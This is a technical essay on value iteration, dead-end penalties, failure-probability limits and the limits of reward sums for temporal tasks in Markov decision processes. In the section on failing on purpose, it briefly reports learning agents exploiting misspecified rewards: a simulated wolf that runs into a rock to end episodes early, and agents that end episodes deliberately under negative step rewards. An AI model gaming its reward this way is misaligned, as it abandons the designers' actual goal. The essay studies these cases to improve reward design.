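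Expected rewards, unlike probabilities, have no natural upper limit such as 1, so interval iteration needs a starting upper bound for them. Baier, Klein and colleagues obtained one in 2017 by bounding the expected number of visits to each state. According to Hartmanns and Kaminski's *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019), these bounds are often very loose in practice, and interval iteration then needs many rounds to tighten them.

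#### Sound value iteration

Quatmann and Katoen's method, sound value iteration, doesn't need a starting bound. For a Markov chain, it tracks two numbers for each undecided state $s$, meaning a state outside the goal that can still reach it. Let $x_k(s)$ be the probability of reaching the goal within $k$ steps and $y_k(s)$ the probability of still being undecided after $k$ steps. Let $u$ be the highest probability of arrival among the undecided states. In the state where it occurs,

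$$u\le x_k+y_k\,u,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u\le\frac{x_k}{1-y_k}.$$

The largest of these ratios over all undecided states is therefore an upper bound on every arrival probability. By the same argument the smallest ratio is a lower bound. Runs that are still undecided after $k$ steps succeed with a probability between these two, so

$$x_k(s)+y_k(s)\min_{s'}\frac{x_k(s')}{1-y_k(s')}\;\le\;v(s)\;\le\;x_k(s)+y_k(s)\max_{s'}\frac{x_k(s')}{1-y_k(s')}.$$

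If the agent always walks in the corridor, then after two steps $x_2$ is 4/9 from cell 1 and 2/3 from cell 2, and $y_2$ is 2/9 from both. The ratios are 4/7 and 6/7, so the bounds for cell 1 are 0.571 and 0.635, much closer together than the 0.444 and 0.667 from interval iteration.

Quatmann and Katoen give a small chain whose answer is 0.75. An agent starting in the first state is still undecided after three steps with probability 0.99996, but all the ratios are exactly 0.75, so the method finds the answer after three rounds. In an MDP, the best actions for $k$ steps can depend on the upper bound on the value after those steps, so the algorithm lowers the bound only as far as its current actions remain optimal. It still requires merging.

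Quatmann and Katoen built the method into Storm and compared it with interval iteration on 130 pairs of a model and a property, with a precision of $10^{-6}$. Their method needed fewer rounds on almost all of them and was about 20% faster on average. A variant that solves the strongly connected parts of a model one at a time was the fastest of the methods with guaranteed bounds, and about as fast as ordinary value iteration.

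Tightening the stopping rule of ordinary value iteration is a less reliable fix. On the MDP for which PRISM and Storm had returned 0.7248 instead of 0.75, lowering the threshold from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-8}$ gave 0.7497, but the error was still about 30,000 times the threshold.

#### Optimistic value iteration

Hartmanns and Kaminski observe that ordinary value iteration is usually accurate but gives no proof of its accuracy. Their method runs value iteration from zero until the values nearly stop changing, adds a small margin to guess an upper bound, and applies the Bellman equation to the guess. If no value rises, the guess is an upper bound on the least solution, by the same principle as the certificates described earlier. If the guess fails, value iteration continues with a stricter stopping rule before the next guess.

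This check works without merging, even when the equation has many solutions. Suppose the agent in the corridor can still wait. After six rounds the values are 0.565 and 0.848, and adding a margin of 0.05 gives guesses of 0.615 and 0.898. Updating the guesses gives 0.599 and 0.872 for walking, and leaves them unchanged for waiting. Neither guess rises, so both are correct upper bounds.

In an example from the paper, the correct answer is 0.5 and value iteration with a threshold of 0.05 stops at 0.42. The first guess, 0.47, rises to 0.476 in the next round, so the algorithm rejects it. Value iteration then continues to 0.474. The next guess, 0.524, falls to 0.519 while the lower bound rises to 0.479, so the algorithm accepts the guess.

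The method isn't guaranteed to stop. A correct upper bound may never pass the check, and without merging, repeated guesses may keep rising toward a solution that is too high. Hartmanns and Kaminski encountered neither problem in their tests.

They compared the methods in their own program, mcsta, on 47 reachability problems and 47 expected-reward problems. Ordinary value iteration returned some wrong answers, more often for expected rewards. The other three methods were correct to within the requested precision wherever a reference result was available. Optimistic value iteration usually took less than 50% longer than ordinary value iteration. In many of the cases where it took much longer, ordinary value iteration gave a wrong answer.

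For reachability, none of the three methods was clearly fastest when each did only the preprocessing it needs. When all three ran on the same preprocessed models and preprocessing time was not counted, optimistic value iteration was faster on all but six problems. For expected rewards, it was usually much faster than interval iteration and somewhat faster than sound value iteration.

In both papers the researchers tested their own method in a program they help develop, which is a reason for some caution about the speed rankings. Hartmanns and Kaminski did have Quatmann's help optimising sound value iteration for their comparison. They left out models that every method solved within a second, so their results are little evidence about small problems.

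### Loops with costs of both signs

A loop can have a total cost of zero even if its individual steps have nonzero costs. Suppose that moving from A to B costs 3 and moving back costs −3. If the agent starts in A, its total cost is 0 whenever it is in A and 3 whenever it is in B. We can still merge the two states, measuring costs from A, if we add 3 to the cost of every exit from B.

Now suppose that a fair coin decides whether each step in a loop costs 1 or −1, and that the agent can leave for the goal at no cost. The average cost per step is 0, but an agent that stays until its total cost is −100 will reach that total with probability one. The same is true for any negative integer, so the expected total cost has no lower bound.

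If the agent can reach the goal from an end component, the component's effect on the optimal cost depends first on the lowest long-run average cost the agent can achieve inside it. If this average is positive, staying a long time leads to a high total cost, so the component can't make the optimal cost minus infinity. If it is negative, the agent can lower its total as far as it likes before leaving. If it is 0, the total is bounded below only if every cycle that the agent can follow at this average has a total cost of 0. Otherwise the total fluctuates as in the coin game, and the agent can wait until it is arbitrarily low.

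The case of a zero average depends on taking the total along each run before averaging. If we average first, the coin game has an expected cost of 0 after any fixed number of steps, whatever rule the agent uses for leaving, so the limit is 0 even though the patient agent ends at −100 with probability one.

When costs have mixed signs, the optimal cost may not even solve the Bellman equation. In another example by Bertsekas and Yu, a fair coin sends the agent into one of two loops, whose running totals alternate between 1 and −1 in opposite order. Bertsekas and Yu define the cost as the lim sup of the expected running total, so it is 1 from the start of either loop. Before the coin toss, the two totals cancel in expectation and the cost is 0, but the Bellman equation requires it to be 1, the average of the two loops' costs. Adding an exit to the goal from every state, at a cost above 2, makes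 a proper policy available but leaves the optimal costs unchanged, because using the exit is never optimal.

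## When the goal may become unreachable: dead ends and their price

Suppose every road to a city carries some risk of a crash, and a crashed car never arrives. Then no policy is proper. If each step outside the goal has a cost of 1, every policy has infinite expected cost, as in the corridor when steps in the pit have a cost. The shortest-path criterion therefore scores a driver who crashes once in a million trips the same as one who crashes on every second trip.

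A crash here is a dead end, a state from which no policy can reach the goal. Kolobov and colleagues sort problems with dead ends by whether the agent can avoid them and, if it can't, by whether the penalty for failure is finite or infinite.

### Dead ends the agent can avoid

An agent can cross a ravine by a bridge that costs 8 and always leads to the goal, or take a cliff path that costs 3 but drops it into the ravine with probability 0.1. The agent can't climb out, and every step in the ravine costs 1, so the cliff path has infinite expected cost and the bridge is optimal.

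Kolobov and colleagues call this class SSPADE. It requires a known starting state and a policy that is certain to reach the goal from there. Every policy that isn't certain to reach the goal must have infinite cost from that state. Value iteration over all states never converges on such a problem, because the ravine's estimated cost rises by 1 in every round. They write that value iteration would need to detect this divergence, and that they knew of no method for doing so.

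A forward search with optimistic (low) cost estimates, like the one in the previous section, avoids the difficulty. The cliff path looks better than the bridge until the ravine's estimated cost exceeds 50. The agent then takes the bridge, and the search can ignore the ravine.

Guillot and Stauffer's simpler remedy is to delete every state that has no path to the goal, along with every action that could lead to such a state, and repeat until nothing changes. In the example, this leaves only the bridge. The procedure needs only a graph search, so it doesn't have to detect diverging values.

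If every road is risky, the procedure deletes the starting state too. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025), which extends the shortest-path problem, still excludes this case by assuming that a proper policy exists.

### A finite price for failure

In an example from Kolobov and colleagues, someone has an expensive concert ticket and remembers on the day of the concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time. A regular flight with a layover is much cheaper, but the person will miss the concert if they miss the connection. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the regular flight can be the better choice.

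The obvious way to model this is to charge a penalty $D$ when the agent enters a dead end, and then stop. Kolobov and colleagues found a paradox in this rule. Take a state with a single action, which costs $\varepsilon(D+1)$ and leads to the goal with probability $\varepsilon$ and to a dead end otherwise. Its expected cost is

$$\varepsilon(D+1)+(1-\varepsilon)D = D+\varepsilon.$$

With $D=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the action costs 1.01 and the state has a value of 100.01. This value is higher than the cost of a dead end, even though the agent can still reach the goal.

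They add that a larger penalty can't resolve the paradox, but this is true in their example only because the action's cost grows with $D$. If the cost stays at 1.01, raising $D$ to 200 gives the state a value of 199.01, which is below the penalty. However, for any $D$, some other state can have the same problem.

The numbers explain what is wrong. A 1% chance of avoiding a penalty of 100 is worth 1, and the agent has to pay 1.01 for it. It would do better to decline, but the model gives it no way to do so. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up anywhere by paying $D$, which ends the run. The Bellman equation becomes

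$$J(s)=\min\Big\{D,\;\min_a\Big[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,J(s')\Big]\Big\}.$$

Giving up works like an extra action that has a penalty of $D$ and leads straight to the goal. The agent can now end the run with certainty from every state, so a proper policy exists and the 1991 results apply. The designer doesn't need to know the dead ends in advance, because their values rise to $D$ and stay there.

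The cap has to apply in every state, as it does in this equation. Kolobov and colleagues also define the cost of a policy as the smaller of $D$ and its expected total. Taken literally, that definition gives every policy a cost of $D$ when crashes are unavoidable, because every policy's expected total is then infinite.

Under this rule, $D$ is the penalty for not reaching the goal for any reason. When $D$ is 150, the agent gives up even if it is certain to reach the goal at a cost of 200. Kolobov and colleagues call this class of problems fSSPUDE.

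### How large should the penalty be?

A safe route costs 20 and succeeds with probability 0.99. A fast route costs 5 and succeeds with probability 0.9. The agent incurs the cost of the route whether or not it succeeds, and a failure costs $D$ on top. The totals are

$$\text{safe: } 20+0.01D,\qquad \text{fast: } 5+0.1D.$$

The two routes have equal expected total reward when $0.09D=15$, so $D\approx166.7$. The safe route gives up 15 units of reward per trip to prevent 0.09 failures, or about 167 per failure prevented. If the failure penalty $D$ is lower than this, the agent takes the fast route.

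| Penalty $D$ | Give up | Fast | Safe | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 20.05 | give up |
| 100 | 100 | 15 | 21 | fast |
| 167 | 167 | 21.70 | 21.67 | safe |
| 500 | 500 | 55 | 25 | safe |

Raising the penalty from 10 to 160 does not change the agent's behaviour, but raising it from 160 to 170 reduces the failure rate from 10% to 1%. Otsubo objects to finite penalties because it is unclear how the penalty affects the probability of failure.

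At the switching point, $D$ does not determine the failure probability. Kolobov and colleagues give an example with $D=4$ in which one action costs 1 and succeeds half the time, and another costs 3 and always succeeds. Both have an expected total cost of 3, so a planner may return either one.

### Failing on purpose

Once steps have costs, a failure penalty that is too small can make failure the best plan. Suppose an agent is 20 steps from its goal, each step costs 1, and the penalty for entering an adjacent failure state is 5. Walking to the goal costs 20, while entering the failure state costs 6 (1 for the step plus the penalty of 5), so an optimal agent enters the failure state on its first move.

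The penalty would have to exceed 19 to prevent this. Even if there is a failure state next to every position, an agent that starts five steps away from the goal still walks to the goal. Tests that start the agent close to the goal would therefore miss the problem.

Risk on the way raises the required penalty. If the journey has an expected cost of $C$ and fails with probability $q$, the agent prefers it to immediate failure when $C+qD<1+D$, which means

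$$D>\frac{C-1}{1-q}.$$

With $C=20$ and $q=0.5$, the penalty has to exceed 38. In the corridor from the first section, where jumping into the pit beat walking, any penalty above 2 makes walking better from cell 1.

A learning agent can behave this way even when failure isn't optimal. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, a newsletter issue based on a Chinese press article, describes a simulated wolf that received 10 points for catching a sheep, −1 for running into a rock and −0.1 for every second that passed. After 20,000 training iterations, the wolf had learned to run into the rock. A failed chase of more than ten seconds lost it more points than hitting the rock did.

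Under these rewards, a wolf that can catch a sheep in less than 110 seconds scores more by doing so than by hitting the rock immediately. The designer blamed the rock-hitting on too little training, and the wolf did eventually learn to catch sheep. Hitting the rock was the better choice only while the wolf was a poor hunter, but an agent that keeps ending its runs early gets little practice at hunting.

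The sign of the step rewards matters even if failure has no explicit penalty. The simulated characters in *DeepMimic* (2018) learn to imitate recorded movements, and a training episode ends early when a character falls. The character then gets zero reward for the remaining steps, which discourages falling because upright steps earn positive rewards. If the step rewards were negative, getting zero for the remaining steps would encourage falling.

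*DERAIL* (2020) turns this into two tests for programs that learn rewards from demonstrations. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or end the episode early. Every step has a reward of 1 in the first test and −1 in the second. Many implementations wrongly fix the value of terminal states at zero. If such a program also gives every other state a negative reward, its agent ends the episode early whatever the demonstrations contain. The agent then does badly on the first test but well on the second, so a researcher who ran only the second would not notice the fault.

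Designers can make deliberate failure less attractive by adding a reward for success. If every run ends in either success or failure, a success reward of 40 and a failure penalty of 15 rank policies the same way as a failure penalty of 55 alone. *Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Far-Range Rocket Landing* (2026) uses rewards of this kind. Before rescaling, a successful landing receives a reward of between 40 and 55 and a crash receives a penalty of between 15 and 51, depending on the rocket's speed, tilt and distance from the target. The penalties for each decision add up to at most about 0.915.

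Without discounting, and ignoring the extra reward for progress, a landing within 60 decisions always scores higher than the mildest crash. The sliding scale of crash penalties also gives an agent that can't land yet a reason to hit the ground slowly and upright. With a flat penalty, all crashes at the same moment would score the same.

### Success first, cost second

Sometimes no finite penalty for a dead end is large enough. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Mount Everest, where every plan carries some risk of death. They compare policies first by their probability of reaching the goal. If two policies tie, they compare costs, counting only the runs that succeed. They call this class of problems iSSPUDE. This ordering is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

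An optimal policy takes two stages to compute.

1. Find the highest probability of success $P^*(s)$ from every state, ignoring costs. This is the MAXPROB task, and it needs trap elimination when the agent can loop.
2. Delete the dead ends and keep only the actions that attain $P^*$. Replace each transition probability by

$$\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)\,P^*(s')}{P^*(s)}$$

and solve the resulting shortest-path problem.

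The new probabilities describe how the agent moves on runs that will eventually succeed. They add up to 1 because $P^*(s)$ is the average of $P^*(s')$ under an action that attains $P^*(s)$. The new problem has no dead ends. Kolobov and colleagues assume that every policy that might miss the goal has infinite cost, and under that assumption the 1991 results apply to the new problem.

#### The cost of runs that fail

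Leaving out failed runs can change which route the agent chooses. Suppose two routes, Steady and Fork, both succeed half the time. Steady costs 20 and then succeeds with probability 0.5. Fork begins with a fair coin toss that puts the agent on one of two roads. The good road costs nothing and succeeds with probability 0.9, while the bad road costs 100 and succeeds with probability 0.1.

Ninety percent of Fork's successful runs use the good road, so the average cost of its successful runs is 10. Steady's average is 20, so Fork is better by this measure. If failed runs are also counted, Fork's average rises to 50 and Steady's stays at 20.

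Otsubo credits Trevizan and Teichteil-Königsbuch with proposing the criterion that chooses Steady, which they named min-cost given max-prob (MCMP). It also maximises the probability of success first, but then minimises the cost of all runs. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) explains that MCMP counts the cost of a failed run only until the goal becomes unreachable, because the agent then gives up.

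This distinction affects a theorem by Kolobov and colleagues. They claim that every problem has a threshold above which a finite penalty $D$ gives exactly the same optimal policies as their infinite-penalty criterion. The claim is right about the probability of success. A stationary policy with failure probability $q$ and expected cost $C$ before the run ends has a total of $C+qD$. There are finitely many such policies to compare, so once $D$ is large enough, one with the lowest $q$ has the lowest total.

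Among policies with the same $q$, however, the one with the lowest $C$ ranks first, and $C$ includes the cost of failed runs. For every penalty above 400, the finite-penalty criterion ranks Steady first, while the infinite-penalty criterion ranks Fork first. The theorem as stated is therefore false, and a large finite penalty gives the MCMP ranking. The same applies to Guillot and Stauffer's suggestion to model the success-first problem with artificial actions of prohibitive cost.

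The threshold can also be very high. If one policy's expected cost is 1 higher than another's but it prevents one failure in a million runs, the penalty has to exceed a million before the agent chooses the safer policy.

#### How the two methods performed

Kolobov and colleagues compared the finite and infinite penalties on 21 problems from international planning competitions, six from the Exploding Blocks World domain and 15 from the Drive domain. Most of the problems had unavoidable dead ends. A finite penalty of 500, chosen by inspecting the problems, gave a policy that was optimal under both criteria every time, so conflicts like the one between Steady and Fork evidently didn't arise.

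Solving the finite-penalty version was at least ten times faster. The gap was largest on problems where the agent could reach the goal with certainty. On these problems, the search for the highest success probability starts with the correct value of 1 everywhere, but the program still has to check all reachable states and actions for traps to confirm it. This check proves that certain success is possible, which ordinary shortest-path algorithms assume.

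Raising the penalty $D$ from 500 to 500 million changed the faster method's solution times by a factor of at most 1.5, because the program recognised most dead ends immediately and set their values to $D$. Without this recognition, a large penalty could slow the method down. If an agent in a dead end incurs a cost of 1 per step and the dead end's estimated value starts at 0, the estimate needs $D$ updates to reach $D$. When Kolobov and colleagues switched the recognition off, solution times rose by orders of magnitude.

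They report knowing of no principled way to choose the penalty, though a suitable value is usually easy to guess. The experiments support this for 21 problems on which they could check the guess with the slower method. Someone who uses only the faster method can't check the guess this way.

### A limit on the probability of failure

Maximising the probability of success before minimising cost can make an agent very cautious, since it accepts any finite cost to prevent one more failure in a billion runs. Otsubo instead sets a limit $\varepsilon$ on the probability of failure and minimises cost among the policies that stay within it.

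If the agent may fail in at most 5% of runs, the fast route from the earlier example is too risky and the safe one is safer than necessary. The lowest average cost comes from choosing between them at random, taking the fast route with probability $4/9$. The agent then fails in exactly 5% of runs, at an average cost of 13.3. No finite penalty for failure makes this mixture the only optimal choice. At a penalty of 166.7 it ties with both routes, and at any other penalty one of the routes alone is better. Otsubo proves that his optimal policies are in general mixtures of deterministic ones.

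The criteria rank the two pairs of routes as follows.

| Criterion | Safe or fast | Steady or Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Finite penalty of 100 | fast | Fork, giving up on the bad road |
| Finite penalty of 500 | safe | Steady |
| Success first, then cost of successful runs | safe | Fork |
| Success first, then cost of all runs (MCMP) | safe | Steady |
| Failure at most 5%, then cost of all runs | fast with probability 4/9 | neither is allowed |

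Otsubo tested the limit on a simulated robot that crosses a square room with two obstacles. The robot moves at constant speed and can only choose how sharply to turn, and a random error affects every turn. Any collision ends the run as a failure. He simulated 100,000 runs for each policy with $\varepsilon=0.05$.

The robot usually made a long detour when its policy minimised the cost of successful runs among the policies with the lowest failure probability. Successful runs cost 19.34 on average, and the robot collided 9 times. With the 5% limit, it took a riskier shortcut more often, which cut the average cost to 16.10 but raised the number of collisions to 3,014. This saved roughly 108 in cost per additional collision, so the limit implies a penalty for failure, though the designer never states one.

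The collision rate of 3% is well below the limit. Otsubo's algorithm replaces the failure probability with a discounted sum that is at least as large, so the resulting policy is guaranteed to stay within the limit in the model. With his discount factor of 0.999 and successful runs of about 16 steps, this sum overstates the failure probability by about 1.5 percentage points, which explains most of the gap between the collision rate and the limit.

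He then raised the cost per step after hitting a wall from 1 to 100. The policy that minimised the cost of all runs under the 5% limit went from hitting walls 250 times to never hitting them, although its collisions with obstacles rose from 2,764 to 3,083. The policy that minimised only the cost of successful runs still hit walls 264 times, compared with 279 before. A criterion that ignores failed runs can't account for some failures being worse than others.

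Minimizing the average cost of successful runs can even make failure the better choice. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent either straight to the goal at a cost of 4 or to a junction, where it can finish at a cost of 10 or crash. If it finishes from the junction, successful runs cost 7 on average. If it crashes there, they cost 4, because the runs that reach the junction no longer count. A 50% limit on the probability of failure would still allow the agent to crash. If the direct route cost 16 instead, finishing would give an average of 13 and crashing 16, so the agent should finish. The best decision at the junction therefore depends on the cost of the direct route, which the agent can no longer take.

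In *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal*, Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017) found the same dependence when maximising the average reward of successful runs. The agent may also have to count its visits to a state, so stationary policies aren't enough. They proved that deciding whether the best average exceeds a given number is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Otsubo's algorithm for the cost of successful runs likewise adds the cost so far to the agent's state. For the cost of all runs, the failure label mentioned earlier is enough.

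## Returning again and again: why no convergent sum expresses it

A patrol robot has to keep returning to a station for as long as it runs. The rewards in the earlier sections depend on events that happen once, such as reaching a goal or entering a failure state, but no single visit decides whether the patrol robot succeeds. It fails if it never returns after its thousandth visit, and it can still succeed after a year away.

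The letter $a$ marks a step the robot spends at the station, and $b$ marks a step it spends elsewhere. A run gives an infinite sequence such as $abbabb\ldots$, and the robot succeeds if the sequence contains infinitely many $a$'s.

### A fixed reward for each place

Suppose the designer gives a reward $r_a$ for every $a$ and $r_b$ for every $b$. Each can be positive, zero or negative, so there are nine combinations, and eight of them fail in the same kind of environment. After each visit, the robot must recharge elsewhere for $n$ steps before it can return. It can also stay away forever. If $r_b$ isn't zero, let $n$ be large enough that $n|r_b|>|r_a|$. Each round of the patrol then adds $r_a+nr_b$, which has the same sign as $r_b$, to the total.

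The table gives the total for patrolling forever, followed by the total for staying away forever.

| Reward at the station | Positive elsewhere | Zero elsewhere | Negative elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | $\infty$ and $\infty$ | $\infty$ and $0$ | $-\infty$ and $-\infty$ |
| Zero | $\infty$ and $\infty$ | $0$ and $0$ | $-\infty$ and $-\infty$ |
| Negative | $\infty$ and $\infty$ | $-\infty$ and $0$ | $-\infty$ and $-\infty$ |

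Staying away ties with patrolling in seven cases and beats it in one. Patrolling wins only when the reward is positive at the station and zero elsewhere, for example +1 and 0. With these rewards, a run has an infinite total exactly when the robot succeeds. But a robot that patrols with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays away forever also has an infinite expected total, so it ties with a robot that is certain to patrol.

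Dividing by the number of steps makes the totals finite, but it rewards frequent visits instead of reliable ones. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that is certain to succeed once every ten steps with one that has a 0.5 probability of succeeding at every step and otherwise fails altogether. The first policy is better at the task, but its long-run average reward is 0.1 and the second's is 0.5.

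Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, describe a similar problem with discounted reward. A robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office and gets a reward for each completed round. A dangling electrical wire blocks the path between two of the rooms. The robot can go the long way round and retrace its steps, or try to fix the wire, which disables the robot with probability 1/5. The shorter route can be worth the risk. The safe round covers six paths and the short one four, so if all four paths between neighbouring rooms take equally long, the risky plan also has the higher average, $0.8/4=0.2$ rounds per path against $1/6$.

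### What a convergent reward would need

Rewards that depend on the history can make the sum converge. Suppose the $k$-th visit gives a reward of $2^{-k}$. After $k$ visits the sum is $1-2^{-k}$, and it converges to 1 only if the visits never stop. So every successful run has a higher total than every failing one.

The expected totals can still rank policies wrongly. Suppose one station closes after ten visits, while a second stays open forever, but the robot breaks down on the way there with probability 0.01. Going to the first station gives an expected total of 0.999 but always fails, while going to the second gives 0.99 and succeeds in 99% of runs.

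To rule out such mistakes in every environment, all successful runs must have the same total, and so must all failing runs. The totals have to be finite, because a 1% chance of an infinite total is worth as much as certainty, and a 1% risk of minus infinity is as bad as certain failure. Now let $R(u)$ be the total of a run $u$, and take two successful runs $u,u'$ and two failing runs $v,v'$. One policy produces $u$ with probability $p$ and $v$ otherwise. Another produces $u'$ with probability $p'$ and $v'$ otherwise. If $p>p'$, the first policy must have the higher total:

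$$p\,R(u)+(1-p)\,R(v) \;>\; p'\,R(u')+(1-p')\,R(v').$$

As $p'$ approaches $p$, the left side must stay at least as large as the right. The same holds with the two pairs of runs swapped, so the sides are equal at $p'=p$. That gives $p\,(R(u)-R(u'))=(1-p)\,(R(v')-R(v))$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so both differences must be zero. After rescaling, successful runs have a total of 1 and failing runs a total of 0.

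This argument assumes that the rewards depend only on the sequence of $a$'s and $b$'s, so the designer can't tailor them to the environment.

### A run whose sum never settles

No reward of this kind exists for the patrol task, however much of the history it uses. Suppose one did. Its partial sums would converge to 1 on every run with infinitely many $a$'s and to 0 on every other run. Suppose also that the robot is in an environment where it can choose $a$ or $b$ at every step, and that it acts as follows.

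1. It stays at the station. If it stayed forever, the sum would converge to 1, so after finitely many steps the sum exceeds 2/3.
2. It then leaves and stays away. If it never came back, the run would contain only finitely many $a$'s and the sum would converge to 0, so after finitely many steps the sum falls below 1/3.
3. It returns to the station and repeats the first two steps forever.

The run contains infinitely many $a$'s, so its sum should converge to 1. But the sum rises above 2/3 and falls below 1/3 infinitely often, so it has no limit. The proof works because a reward can depend on the past but not on the future. While the robot is at the station, its rewards are the same whether or not it leaves later.

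No convergent sum expresses persistence either, such as the task where the robot must eventually leave the station for good. Suppose some reward summed to 1 on runs with finitely many $a$'s and to 0 on the others. Negating every reward and adding 1 to the first one would then give a convergent reward for the patrol task, which is impossible.

If the rewards come from a device with finitely many memory states, the robot can produce the contradiction by repeating a fixed cycle of moves. The device must be in the same state at two different times when step 1 begins, and the robot can repeat its moves between those two times forever. The rewards then repeat too, so the sum rises and falls by more than 1/3 in every cycle.

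The proof doesn't exclude sums that oscillate. Suppose the robot gets +1 for entering the station and −1 for leaving it. The partial sum is then 1 while the robot is there and 0 while it is elsewhere. The lim sup along a run is 1 exactly when the robot visits the station infinitely often, and the lim inf is 1 exactly when it eventually stays there forever. Quatmann and Katoen take the lim sup along each run, so the expected total is the probability of recurrence. Baier and colleagues take the lim inf, so it is the probability of persistence. They call their choice arbitrary, but in this example it changes which task the reward expresses.

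Value iteration from zero doesn't compute either probability. After $k$ rounds, it gives the highest probability of being at the station after $k$ steps. That probability can be 1 for every $k$ even if the robot can visit only once, as long as it can choose when.

### Tasks whose verdict settles

Reachability and safety avoid the oscillation because the outcome of each task changes at most once. A reachability task succeeds permanently when the agent first reaches the target, and a safety task fails permanently when the agent first enters an unsafe state.

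When $m$ such tasks are combined with "and", "or" and "not", the combined verdict can change only when the verdict on one of the tasks does, so it changes at most $m$ times. A finite automaton can track all the tasks if each is one that a finite automaton can recognise. The designer gives +1 when the combined verdict changes from failure to success and −1 when it changes back, with an extra 1 at the start if the verdict begins as success. The running sum is then 1 whenever the current verdict is success and 0 whenever it is failure. It eventually stops changing, so the expected total is the probability of success.

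The absolute rewards on any run add up to at most $m+1$, so Hordijk's result from the first section applies to a finite MDP whose states include the automaton's state. Some optimal policy therefore needs no memory beyond the automaton's state.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The task combines reaching the station with never returning to it. The car gets +1 for the first visit, −1 for the second and 0 for any later one, so its expected total reward is the probability of exactly one visit.

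The verdict on a conditional requirement can also change twice. Suppose a guard who opens a vault must also check the alarm panel, either before or after. The verdict starts as success, becomes failure if the guard opens the vault before checking the panel, and returns to success when the guard checks it.

Among tasks that a finite automaton can recognise, loops determine exactly which ones total undiscounted reward can express. The automaton reads the run one step at a time, and whether the run succeeds depends on which states the automaton visits infinitely often. A loop is a sequence of steps that takes the automaton from a state back to itself. Repeating a loop forever leads to either success or failure.

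If the automaton can reach a state with both a successful loop and a failing one, no convergent sum equals the verdict. A run can repeat the successful loop until the sum exceeds 2/3, then the failing loop until it falls below 1/3, and keep alternating in this way. The sum then never converges, although it would have to whether the run counts as a success or a failure.

If no state has both kinds of loop, the rewards of +1 and −1 work. Call a set of states a group if the automaton can reach each of them from the others. A loop that visits every state in a group shares a state with every other loop there, so all the loops must be of the same kind, and the verdict is the same throughout the group. The automaton can't return to a group it has left, so the verdict changes at most as many times as there are groups.

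The patrol task needs an automaton with two states, one for "at the station" and one for "elsewhere". From "elsewhere", staying away is a failing loop, and going to the station and back is a successful one. In the petrol station task, the automaton's states record whether there have been no visits, one visit or more than one. The count never decreases, so no state has both kinds of loop.

### The hierarchy of temporal properties

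Computer scientists classified tasks of this kind long before anyone tried to turn them into rewards. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) starts with a set $\Phi$ of finite sequences, considers the beginnings of a run, and defines four basic classes and two compound ones.

| Class | A run succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Safety | all its beginnings are in $\Phi$ |
| Guarantee (reachability) | at least one beginning is in $\Phi$ |
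| Recurrence | infinitely many beginnings are in $\Phi$ |
| Persistence | all but finitely many beginnings are in $\Phi$ |
| Obligation | it satisfies a given Boolean combination of safety and guarantee properties |
| Reactivity | it satisfies a given Boolean combination of recurrence and persistence properties |

Among tasks that finite automata can recognise, the obligation class consists of exactly those with convergent sums. The guard's conditional requirement is a typical member. Manna and Pnueli divide the class into infinitely many levels by how many such requirements a task combines, and each level contains tasks found in no lower level. The number of verdict changes is therefore limited for each obligation task, but no single limit holds for all of them.

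Every obligation property is both a recurrence and a persistence property, and so is every property expressed by a convergent sum. Suppose the sum converges to 1 on success and to 0 on failure, and let $\Phi$ contain the beginnings whose sum exceeds 1/2. If a run succeeds, all but finitely many of its beginnings are in $\Phi$, and if it fails, only finitely many are. Success is therefore equivalent to having infinitely many beginnings in $\Phi$, and also to having all but finitely many there.

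Conversely, any task in the overlap has a convergent sum if memory is unlimited. Because the task is a recurrence property, there is a set of beginnings such that a run succeeds exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are in the set. Because the task is also a persistence property, there is a second set such that a run fails exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are in that one. The verdict at each step is success if the run's most recent beginning in either set was in the first, and failure if it was in the second. On every run, beginnings from one of the sets eventually stop occurring, so the verdict settles.

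Manna and Pnueli state without proof that the overlap is exactly the obligation class. This holds for finite automata but not for arbitrary tasks. Suppose a run begins with $n$ $b$'s before its first $a$, and succeeds if the number of later $a$'s, counted only up to $n$, is odd. The verdict changes at most $n$ times, so the sum of its changes converges. But $n$ can be arbitrarily large, so no finite Boolean combination of safety and guarantee properties expresses the task.

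Landweber (1969), in *Decision Problems for ω-Automata*, had already proved the central facts about finite automata. To show that "only finitely many 1s" is not a recurrence property, he built a run much like the one above. It adds 0s until the beginning built so far is in the proposed set $\Phi$, then adds a 1, and repeats this forever. Infinitely many of the run's beginnings are then in $\Phi$, but the run contains infinitely many 1s.

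Landweber also showed that a finite automaton's task is a recurrence property exactly when combining a successful loop with any other loop through the same state gives a successful loop. If a task is in the overlap, both it and its complement meet this condition. No state can then have both a successful loop and a failing one, because their combination would be both successful and failing. This agrees with the boundary for convergent sums. Neither Landweber nor Manna and Pnueli consider rewards, so their papers do not contain the steps that connect sums to these classes.

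Convergent sums can express many of the tasks that people specify in practice. The documentation of Spot, a software tool for temporal logic and automata, sorts a published list of 55 common task patterns by the most precise class each belongs to. The list contains 37 safety properties, one guarantee property and two obligation properties, all of which convergent sums can express. They cannot express the other 15, which are 12 recurrence properties, one persistence property and two reactivity properties.

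### When the designer knows the environment

A designer who knows the environment can use a weaker reward that may score some policies incorrectly, as long as the highest total equals the highest probability of success and maximizing the total leads the agent to a policy that achieves that probability.

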